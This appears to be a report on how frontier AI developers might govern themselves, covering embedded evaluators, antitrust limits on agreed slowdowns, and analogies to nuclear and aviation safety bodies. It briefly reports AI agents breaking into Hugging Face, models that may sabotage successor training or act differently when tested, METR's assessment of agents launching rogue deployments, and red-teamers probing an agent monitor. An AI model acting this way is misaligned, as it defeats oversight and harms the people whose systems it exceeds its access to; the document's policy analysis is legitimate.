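Chemical companies faced a similar problem after Bhopal, but their Responsible Care programme at first had few of INPO's oversight mechanisms. American companies adopted it in 1988, and their trade association required members to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, dealings with neighbours and other matters. Members largely assessed themselves, no outsider had to check their answers, and the association didn't expel companies that performed badly.

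Unlike INPO, the programme had plenty of non-members to compare with its members. King and Lenox used government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility's releases with what they would expect for its size and line of business. By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can't rely on peer pressure alone when membership protects a company whatever it does.

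In two studies published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, which is worse than King and Lenox's result. But they also estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because explosions are more noticeable than slightly higher emissions. If AI companies behave similarly, a weak club might reduce embarrassing incidents while doing little about unsafe practices that outsiders can't see.

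### Whether airlines compete on safety

US airlines often say they don't compete on safety, and in some ways this is true. Since 2007 many of them have pooled flight-recorder data and pilots' voluntary reports in a system that MITRE, a non-profit, runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MITRE removes identifying details, so an airline can compare itself with the industry but can't look up a named rival's mistakes. The system therefore gives airlines very little they could use in advertisements.

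Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies also work together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which they set up in the late 1990s. It studies accidents, estimates how much risk each remedy would remove, and asks its members to adopt the best ones. It aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and afterwards reported that it had cut fatality risk by 83%. The two measures differ, since fatality risk also reflects how many of the people aboard die. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few bad years can distort the baseline, and aircraft were improving anyway. Even so, the improvement was large and its method was sensible, so the team probably deserves a good part of the credit.

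The claim that airlines don't compete on safety is less convincing when money is involved. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, investigators and Congress examined fatigue, training and pay at the small carriers that compete for the big airlines' contracts. Airlines have also occasionally advertised their precautions. In 1986 Pan Am promoted a new security programme and charged passengers $5 for it. Two years later a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and a jury found that the airline had committed wilful misconduct.

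Sharing data also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when helicopters and airliners had come worryingly close near the airport. OpenAI had a similar failure when one of its teams saw the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

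The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes and publishes reports that name the airlines, so the public still gets criticism of airlines even if they say little about one another. If AI developers stopped criticising each other and no equivalent body existed, the criticism might disappear.

### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers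 every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so testing a finished model couldn't have prevented it. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and the company said on 15 October that it had begun giving METR's team embedded access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged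 material or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | Its findings without approval, with redactions it can challenge publicly | None announced in October |
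| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined information. METR can then object publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a clever compromise because readers learn of any dispute, even if they can't judge it.

Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to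 approve whole reports. The talks with Anthropic had reportedly progressed by 8 October, before Reuters published its story, so press criticism can't fully explain the better terms.

OpenAI has matched the promise. In its clearest action so far, it let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to watch for misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results on 22 October. METR had published results from a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. The OpenAI exercise was useful, but it was much more limited than giving a team continuing access across the company.

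### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

METR had meanwhile been investigating how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from using AI to do the research. The investigation began before the embedded programme and followed different rules. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published the results on 5 November.

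Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of the information Anthropic gave it. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train them, records of how efficient its methods had become, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members, though some sensitive subjects were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

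METR's main measurement used an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

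METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which was very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers, since the models could not yet make the most important contributions alone. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

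The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The index is also limited because it measures tasks that are easy to grade, and real research is messier. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

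No rival could have produced this analysis, because most of the evidence for acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released. The same index without the newest of them had suggested a figure of about 1.7. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

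Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR and promised a company report assessing Anthropic against its policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have seldom answered each other so calmly. But METR's finding wasn't obviously bad for business, since investors about to buy Anthropic's shares might have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast.

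An earlier review was a harder test of cooperation. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. The criticism resembles Noam Brown's complaint that Anthropic's tests were weak, but METR had read non-public material and wasn't selling a competing model. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access.

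### How independent the evaluators are

METR doesn't depend on developers for its income. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. However, it does rely on developers for access, and METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied free use of their models. The list also shows how much this access matters, since its only assessments without company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, so it sometimes examines work that it helped to shape.

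Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and in December 2025 Accenture announced a large partnership with Anthropic to train Accenture's staff on Claude and sell services built on it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but a consultancy that owns no shares can still have a lot of business to lose.

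The biggest weakness of the autumn review was that Anthropic controlled what was published. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the cuts and say which findings depended on the missing material, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust. McCandlish accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

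The second reason is good because a report on dangerous acceleration shouldn't help other developers accelerate. But it could justify hiding almost anything about how a company makes progress, and Anthropic made the decision itself. The narrower redactions promised to METR's embedded team should be an improvement. They will be most informative when METR first wants to publish something that Anthropic badly wants to keep secret.

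Comparing companies is harder still. The autumn review covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google was speeding up more. METR had come closer to an industry-wide inspection in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

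METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the compromises this cooperation involved. Each of the four companies received a private report, could choose what non-public information METR might disclose, and could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim if it was hard to defend and didn't affect the main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But readers could not tell which company was the most careless, so a careless company had less to fear.

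### What the nuclear industry had that AI lacks

| | US nuclear plants | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | Every company that runs a plant | Four developers in METR's pilot, without xAI |
| **Results** | A grade on a common scale | Separate findings, with comparisons avoided |
| **Who sees rivals' results** | All the chief executives, once a year | Nobody outside the evaluator, unless published |
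| **Cost of a bad result** | Higher insurance premiums and embarrassment among peers | Mostly public embarrassment |
| **Last resort** | A regulator that can shut the plant | No US regulator with a comparable power over models |

Developers could copy some of this fairly quickly. METR could show the chief executives a private comparison, even if it left the companies' names out of its public report. A company that quit would at least have to explain itself to its competitors. Compulsory evaluators, which Amodei has proposed, would solve the participation problem, but they would still need a common scale.

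The difference in competition is harder to remove. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they lost almost nothing by showing each other how they ran their reactors. At an AI company, the information a good inspector needs is often what a competitor would like to steal. This is a strong reason to prefer independent evaluators to INPO's borrowed staff, and also explains why developers fight so hard over what those evaluators publish.

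Nuclear plants also change slowly enough that an inspection every couple of years is useful. Anthropic, by contrast, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, at least one of them during METR's review.

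## What competition, advertising and securities law allow

Unlike the nuclear companies, AI developers compete for the same customers, so the law limits how closely they may cooperate but leaves them fairly free to criticise each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It does not cover a company that independently criticises a rival, because that company has made no agreement. Accurate criticism also helps customers choose, and American courts seldom treat even false criticism as an antitrust violation.

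The European Union is stricter about what dominant companies say and about criticism that competitors plan together. In 2024 the European Commission fined the drug company Teva €462.6 million, partly for spreading misleading claims about a competing medicine. In a 2018 case about Roche and Novartis, the EU's highest court considered an alleged agreement to exaggerate the dangers of treating eye patients with a cheap cancer drug, which doctors were using instead of a much more expensive one. The court held that such an agreement would restrict competition by its object, regardless of its effects. OpenAI and Anthropic may each warn about open-weight models, but they would be unwise to agree to exaggerate the risks.

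### Why a safety motive is not a defence

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to good results.

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve products or advance technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place.

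In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had chosen competition, so an industry couldn't justify restricting it by arguing that it was dangerous. Safety can still count when it makes a product better for its buyers, but AI developers also worry about catastrophes whose victims may never have been customers.

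EU law is slightly more open to the argument that public benefits can justify cooperation between rivals. The Commission's 2023 guidelines let companies count some benefits to the wider public if their customers make up a substantial part of that public. Everyone who uses a chatbot would gain from avoiding an engineered epidemic. No EU court has yet ruled on such an argument from AI developers.

### From shared warnings to an agreed delay

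Sharing information about vulnerabilities carries the least risk, because details of a new jailbreak don't reveal prices, customers or release dates. In 2014 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. EU law is much the same, and the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive requires member states to allow such exchanges.

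The legal risk rises when companies decide together what to do about a warning. If five developers each receive a report about a suspicious account and separately decide to block it, a court is less likely to see a group boycott than if they agree to block it. This may explain some testimony from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The companies' widely reported cooperation against Chinese copying was therefore narrower than reports suggested. The article attributes much of this caution to antitrust fears, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposed exemption. Citing antitrust law also makes a company look better than admitting that it won't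 cooperate because it dislikes a rival.

Setting a safety standard is usually lawful in the United States under the rule of reason, but the companies writing it may use it against a competitor. In one case, steel companies recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won the vote by 394 to 390, but in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a plastics company's antitrust verdict. An AI standard could similarly require tests that only the largest developers can afford, or security measures that no open-weight model could satisfy. The European Commission's guidelines therefore favour standards that anyone can help to write and nobody has to adopt.

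Companies can also use a common standard to keep safety down. BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler met for years to discuss the equipment that cleans diesel exhaust, and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers should probably agree on a minimum standard and say explicitly that any of them may exceed it.

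Exchanging data on future models is riskier, because companies compete on training budgets, expected capabilities and release dates. American courts generally apply the rule of reason to an exchange of information, but they may also treat it as evidence of a secret agreement. EU law is stricter. The Commission's guidelines include future product characteristics among the information whose exchange can be unlawful by its object, and one meeting can be enough for an infringement. Passing the data through a trade association or an evaluator doesn't remove the risk if each company can still work out its rivals' plans, and averaging the data offers little protection when there are only five companies. A private comparison by METR for the chief executives would therefore need to cover safeguards and leave out capabilities and release dates.

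An agreement to delay training or release is the legally riskiest of the four. Formally, it is a deal between competitors to limit output, which American courts ordinarily treat as illegal *per se*. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". Felstead applies the American rule to several versions of a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

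- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, they risk condemnation *per se*.

Felstead also points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable are what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is so large. But a company relying on that would risk years of lawsuits, triple damages, and action by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that companies would face much less legal risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety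 research and each chose its own development schedule.

A company may always delay its own work without a rival's consent. For example, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had postponed its next big training run until at least January and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

The law is less clear on whether a company may publicly offer to slow down if others do, as Anthropic did in June. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed coupon booklets, of using a call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis had to settle even though the rival hadn't accepted. A similar case over AI risk seems unlikely, since an argument about catastrophe is largely political speech. Developers would still be wise to leave dates and training budgets out of their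 offers.

### Guidance and exemptions in late 2026

American companies had less official guidance in 2026 than two years earlier, because the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had said that the agencies would generally not challenge a collaboration whose members held no more than 20% of any affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The largest AI developers together would almost certainly have exceeded that share, and the 20% rule never covered agreements that are illegal *per se*. So the withdrawal probably made the companies' lawyers more nervous but changed little about what the companies could do.

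The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. In September Stanley Woodward, who runs the DOJ's antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A company can also request a business review letter, in which the DOJ states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning, and that federal guidance doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

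The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA) gives companies firmer protection by exempting the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) noted. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the latest extension ran only to 11 December 2026. The House had voted to extend the law to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate hadn't begun to debate its own version. CISA is also about conventional cybersecurity, so it probably covers a software flaw that an AI model discovers, but probably not a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen.

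No exemption for AI safety had become law by early December. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July. It would let companies share information and assistance on six kinds of serious AI risk, including weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit training or release to reduce those risks, provided they first told the DOJ in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The government could still stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risk overall.

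That is a demanding test, because a delay that reduces risk may also save each company a great deal of money. The bill's other safeguards are weaker. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office says that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill's text applies that list only to the protection for sharing information. An agreed delay is subject to the purpose test instead. Companies would have to notify the DOJ but wouldn't need its approval, and the notices would be secret, so smaller competitors might never learn of an agreement. An American exemption also wouldn't bind the European Commission.

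Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill. The bill was still under negotiation on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the proposal doesn't pass by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

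Accounts differ on what the companies wanted. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a request for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* said that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for safety measures. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious either way, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One argued that the agencies shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it.

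Shared warnings and open standards need clearer guidance more than a new law. Guidance would help much less with a binding agreement to delay training, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a court could still rule the agreement illegal *per se*.

### Asking the government for a common rule

Competitors have much more freedom when they ask the government to restrict them all. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign in Pennsylvania to get laws that would hurt truckers' business. Much of the campaign was run through organisations that looked independent. The truckers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads. It held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the campaign is deceptive and meant to damage a competitor.

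OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore draft a bill together and lobby for it, including one that requires every developer to delay training. Amodei asked Congress for rules of this sort in his November essay. If Congress passed them, each company would be obeying the law, and there would be no private agreement to condemn. Article 101 also doesn't apply when a law leaves companies no choice about how to act.

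The companies couldn't start the delay together while they waited for Congress. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to ask for the law they wanted, but not to organise a boycott to get it.

Encouragement from officials doesn't protect an agreement from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Court refused to excuse oil companies whose scheme federal employees had known about and tacitly approved. The White House accord that developers signed in September 2026 would therefore not protect an agreed delay. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning is modelled on the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which has considerable protection from antitrust suits because a federal agency supervises it under a statute. As planned, the AI companies'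 body would have no such supervision, so courts would probably treat it like any other private association.

### False advertising and defamation

Under the Lanham Act, a company can sue a competitor whose advertising misrepresents either company's products or commercial activities. The advertisement must make a factual claim that matters to buyers and has harmed, or is likely to harm, the company suing. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim has deceived people. If the claim is true but misleading, the company usually needs evidence of deception, such as a survey. This requirement would have made it hard for OpenAI to sue over what Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements implied.

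Vague boasts, such as calling a chatbot "the responsible choice", are usually lawful because nobody can prove them false. A claim that a rival's model helps with twice as many bomb-making requests needs good tests to support it, and publishing the methods also helps. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a false-advertising claim over a scientific article about drugs for premature babies, although one manufacturer had paid for the study and promoted its findings. The court didn't want to settle a scientific dispute when the article had accurately described its data and methods. Under this reasoning, the test results that OpenAI and Anthropic published about each other in 2025 would be well protected even if some turned out to be wrong.

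EU advertising law is stricter than American law. A comparison must concern relevant features that people can verify, and it may not denigrate a competitor. The rules also cover advertisements that identify a competitor only by implication, so leaving out a rival's name gives an advertiser less protection than it does in America.

Defamation law also applies outside advertising, and an American company or executive who sues must show that a statement about them was factual, false and damaging. Public figures, which Altman and Amodei almost certainly are, must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored serious doubts about it. When Altman called Anthropic "authoritarian", he was expressing an opinion. Amodei's memo calling Altman's statements "straight up lies" was closer to a factual claim, because it is sometimes possible to prove whether someone lied.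 To win a defamation case, Altman would still have had to show that Amodei didn't believe the charge or had serious doubts about it.

The law in some European countries favours the target more. In Germany, for example, the speaker generally has to prove that a damaging factual claim is true.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, investors who lose money have been able to sue over misleading statements. The main rule covers false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, and statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Under this rule, investors have to show that the company acted knowingly or, in most courts, very recklessly. The company can be liable for errors in the prospectus even if they were honest mistakes.

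These rules apply to an executive's social media posts as well as to formal reports. In 2018 Elon Musk posted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A jury later found him not liable in a suit by investors, so a careless post doesn't always lead to damages.

The rules affect criticism because a statement about a rival often implies a claim about the speaker. If Anthropic says that a competitor releases models without proper security tests, investors may reasonably conclude that Anthropic runs those tests on its own models.

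| Statement by Anthropic | Ordinary legal position | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| A rival released a model without a safety report, and this is true | Lawful | Little, if Anthropic publishes its own reports |
| A rival's model did worse in tests with published methods | Well protected in the United States | Riskier if Anthropic leaves out a serious failure of its own |
| Claude is safer than a rival's model | Needs evidence if the claim is specific | Riskier, because customers' trust affects the share price |
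| A rival overstates its revenue | Possible defamation if false | Riskier if the claim makes Anthropic look bigger by comparison, or if the rival is listed too |
| A rival's leaders are reckless | Usually opinion in the United States | Little, unless it implies something false about Anthropic |

This liability makes some of Anthropic's claims about its own restraint more believable, as it does the revenue figures in the prospectus. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, accepted that the schedule for training a new model had probably moved, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, but objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. The law is less strict about promises about the future. After a flotation, companies get some protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings.

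A stock market listing also complicates the exchange of warnings. If a Google engineer learns through the Frontier Model Forum that Claude has a serious flaw and sells Anthropic shares before the news is public, the engineer could be guilty of insider trading. If Anthropic decides that a cyberattack it has suffered matters to investors, it generally has four business days from that decision to announce the attack. Neither rule prevents Anthropic from warning its rivals, but its lawyers will want to know who received the warning and when.

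AI developers may also become wary of admitting their own faults. When an Anthropic researcher criticised xAI in 2025, for example, he conceded that his own company's releases had problems. A shareholder's lawyer could now quote a remark like that in court. Anthropic could reduce the risk by reporting its own failures fully and promptly, but a cautious lawyer might instead advise its researchers to say nothing about xAI.

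## Combining pressure with concessions, and the 2026 exchange over slowing AI

A developer that stops criticising its rivals because its lawyers advise it to gives them no new reason to trust it. It could keep criticising them and also offer to give up something it values. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this in the Cold War. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

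### Osgood's method

One side acts first, without waiting for an agreement:

1. It says that it wants to reduce tension and announces a limited concession, with a date.
2. It makes the concession on time, in a way the other side can check.
3. It invites the other side to do something similar but doesn't require it.
4. It keeps enough strength to resist exploitation, and answers any hostile act in proportion.
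5. If the other side responds, it makes a larger concession.

Two players who both use tit for tat can keep retaliating against each other indefinitely. Osgood's method can end the feud because one side accepts a small loss it chose in advance.

The concession also tests whether the rival is willing to slow down. As an invented example, suppose developer A thinks it 40% likely that its rival B is willing. A willing rival would match a small concession 90% of the time, and an unwilling one would match it 30% of the time, for the good publicity. If B matches it, A's estimate rises to 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 67%. In the assurance game A should take care if its estimate is above 50%, so one matched step changes its decision. If B doesn't respond, the estimate falls to about 9%. Matching has to require some sacrifice for this to work. Otherwise an unwilling rival might also match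 90% of the time, and B's response would leave A's estimate at 40%.

The usual historical example is President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would open in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the authorities stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in 1967.

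The episode was a weak test, because several other factors favoured the same outcome. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders the previous October, and Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and both countries went on testing underground.

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested Osgood's method by having students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. In a 1978 experiment with Michael Collins, an opponent that followed the method got more cooperation than one that played tit for tat, one that cooperated half the time or one that mostly competed. The method worked on groups as well as individuals, and later experiments found that it also worked on people who had started out competitively. But the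 programmed opponent always did what it had announced, and the students could see this immediately. AI developers usually have to take an announcement about a rival's training on trust.

### Conditional promises and separate critics

A more cautious developer can promise to slow down only if its rivals do. This condition keeps rivals from exploiting its restraint, but the promise may never take effect. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

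The objection is stronger than it may look. If each of four rivals is 80% likely to join, and they decide independently, the chance that all four join is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the promise takes effect when any three join, the chance is 82%. The easier condition also makes the promise better evidence that a developer is sincere. In the earlier illustration, an insincere developer gained 4 from a reputation for safety and lost 6 from a delay. If the promise requires all four rivals, its expected loss is about 2.5, so it would still make the promise. If the promise requires only three, the expected loss is about 4.9, which is more than the reputation is worth, so it would stay silent. This makes the large assumption that companies keep such promises once the condition is met.

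A third possibility is a division of labour in which some people criticise harshly and others negotiate. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how the public responds to this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, people read about a moderate group in a social movement, such as the animal rights movement, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but people supported it more when the other group used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and people identified with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

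The experiments measured public support for the moderates, so they can't show whether a criticised company becomes more willing to cooperate. They also compared separate groups. A chief executive who insults a rival and then proposes a joint project is unlikely to get the same benefit, because his audience sees only one organisation. The result gives a safety-focused developer some reason to leave the harshest criticism to campaigners, although campaigners who only demand more than the developer does may not make it look moderate.

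### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

Before 2026, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". It also called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems. OpenAI therefore didn't need to get the idea of an agreed limit from Anthropic, which complicates any claim that one company was responding to the other.

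On 3 June 2026, OpenAI published a report saying that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules for AI. A day later, Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and promised to help build systems that would make a slowdown credible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described these as different approaches. By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing standards agreed between developers.

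On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The letter had 1,293 signatures within two days, according to Notebookcheck. Nearly half of the first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, and 330 worked at OpenAI. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed as individuals.

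The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its model training because of it. He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners. The letter was a sensible response because it called for a way to verify a slowdown without committing anyone to one in the meantime. But because it committed nobody, it was a very weak signal of what any company would do.

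The criticism continued in August, when Altman talked about people so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE wrote that this was almost certainly a veiled reference to Amodei.

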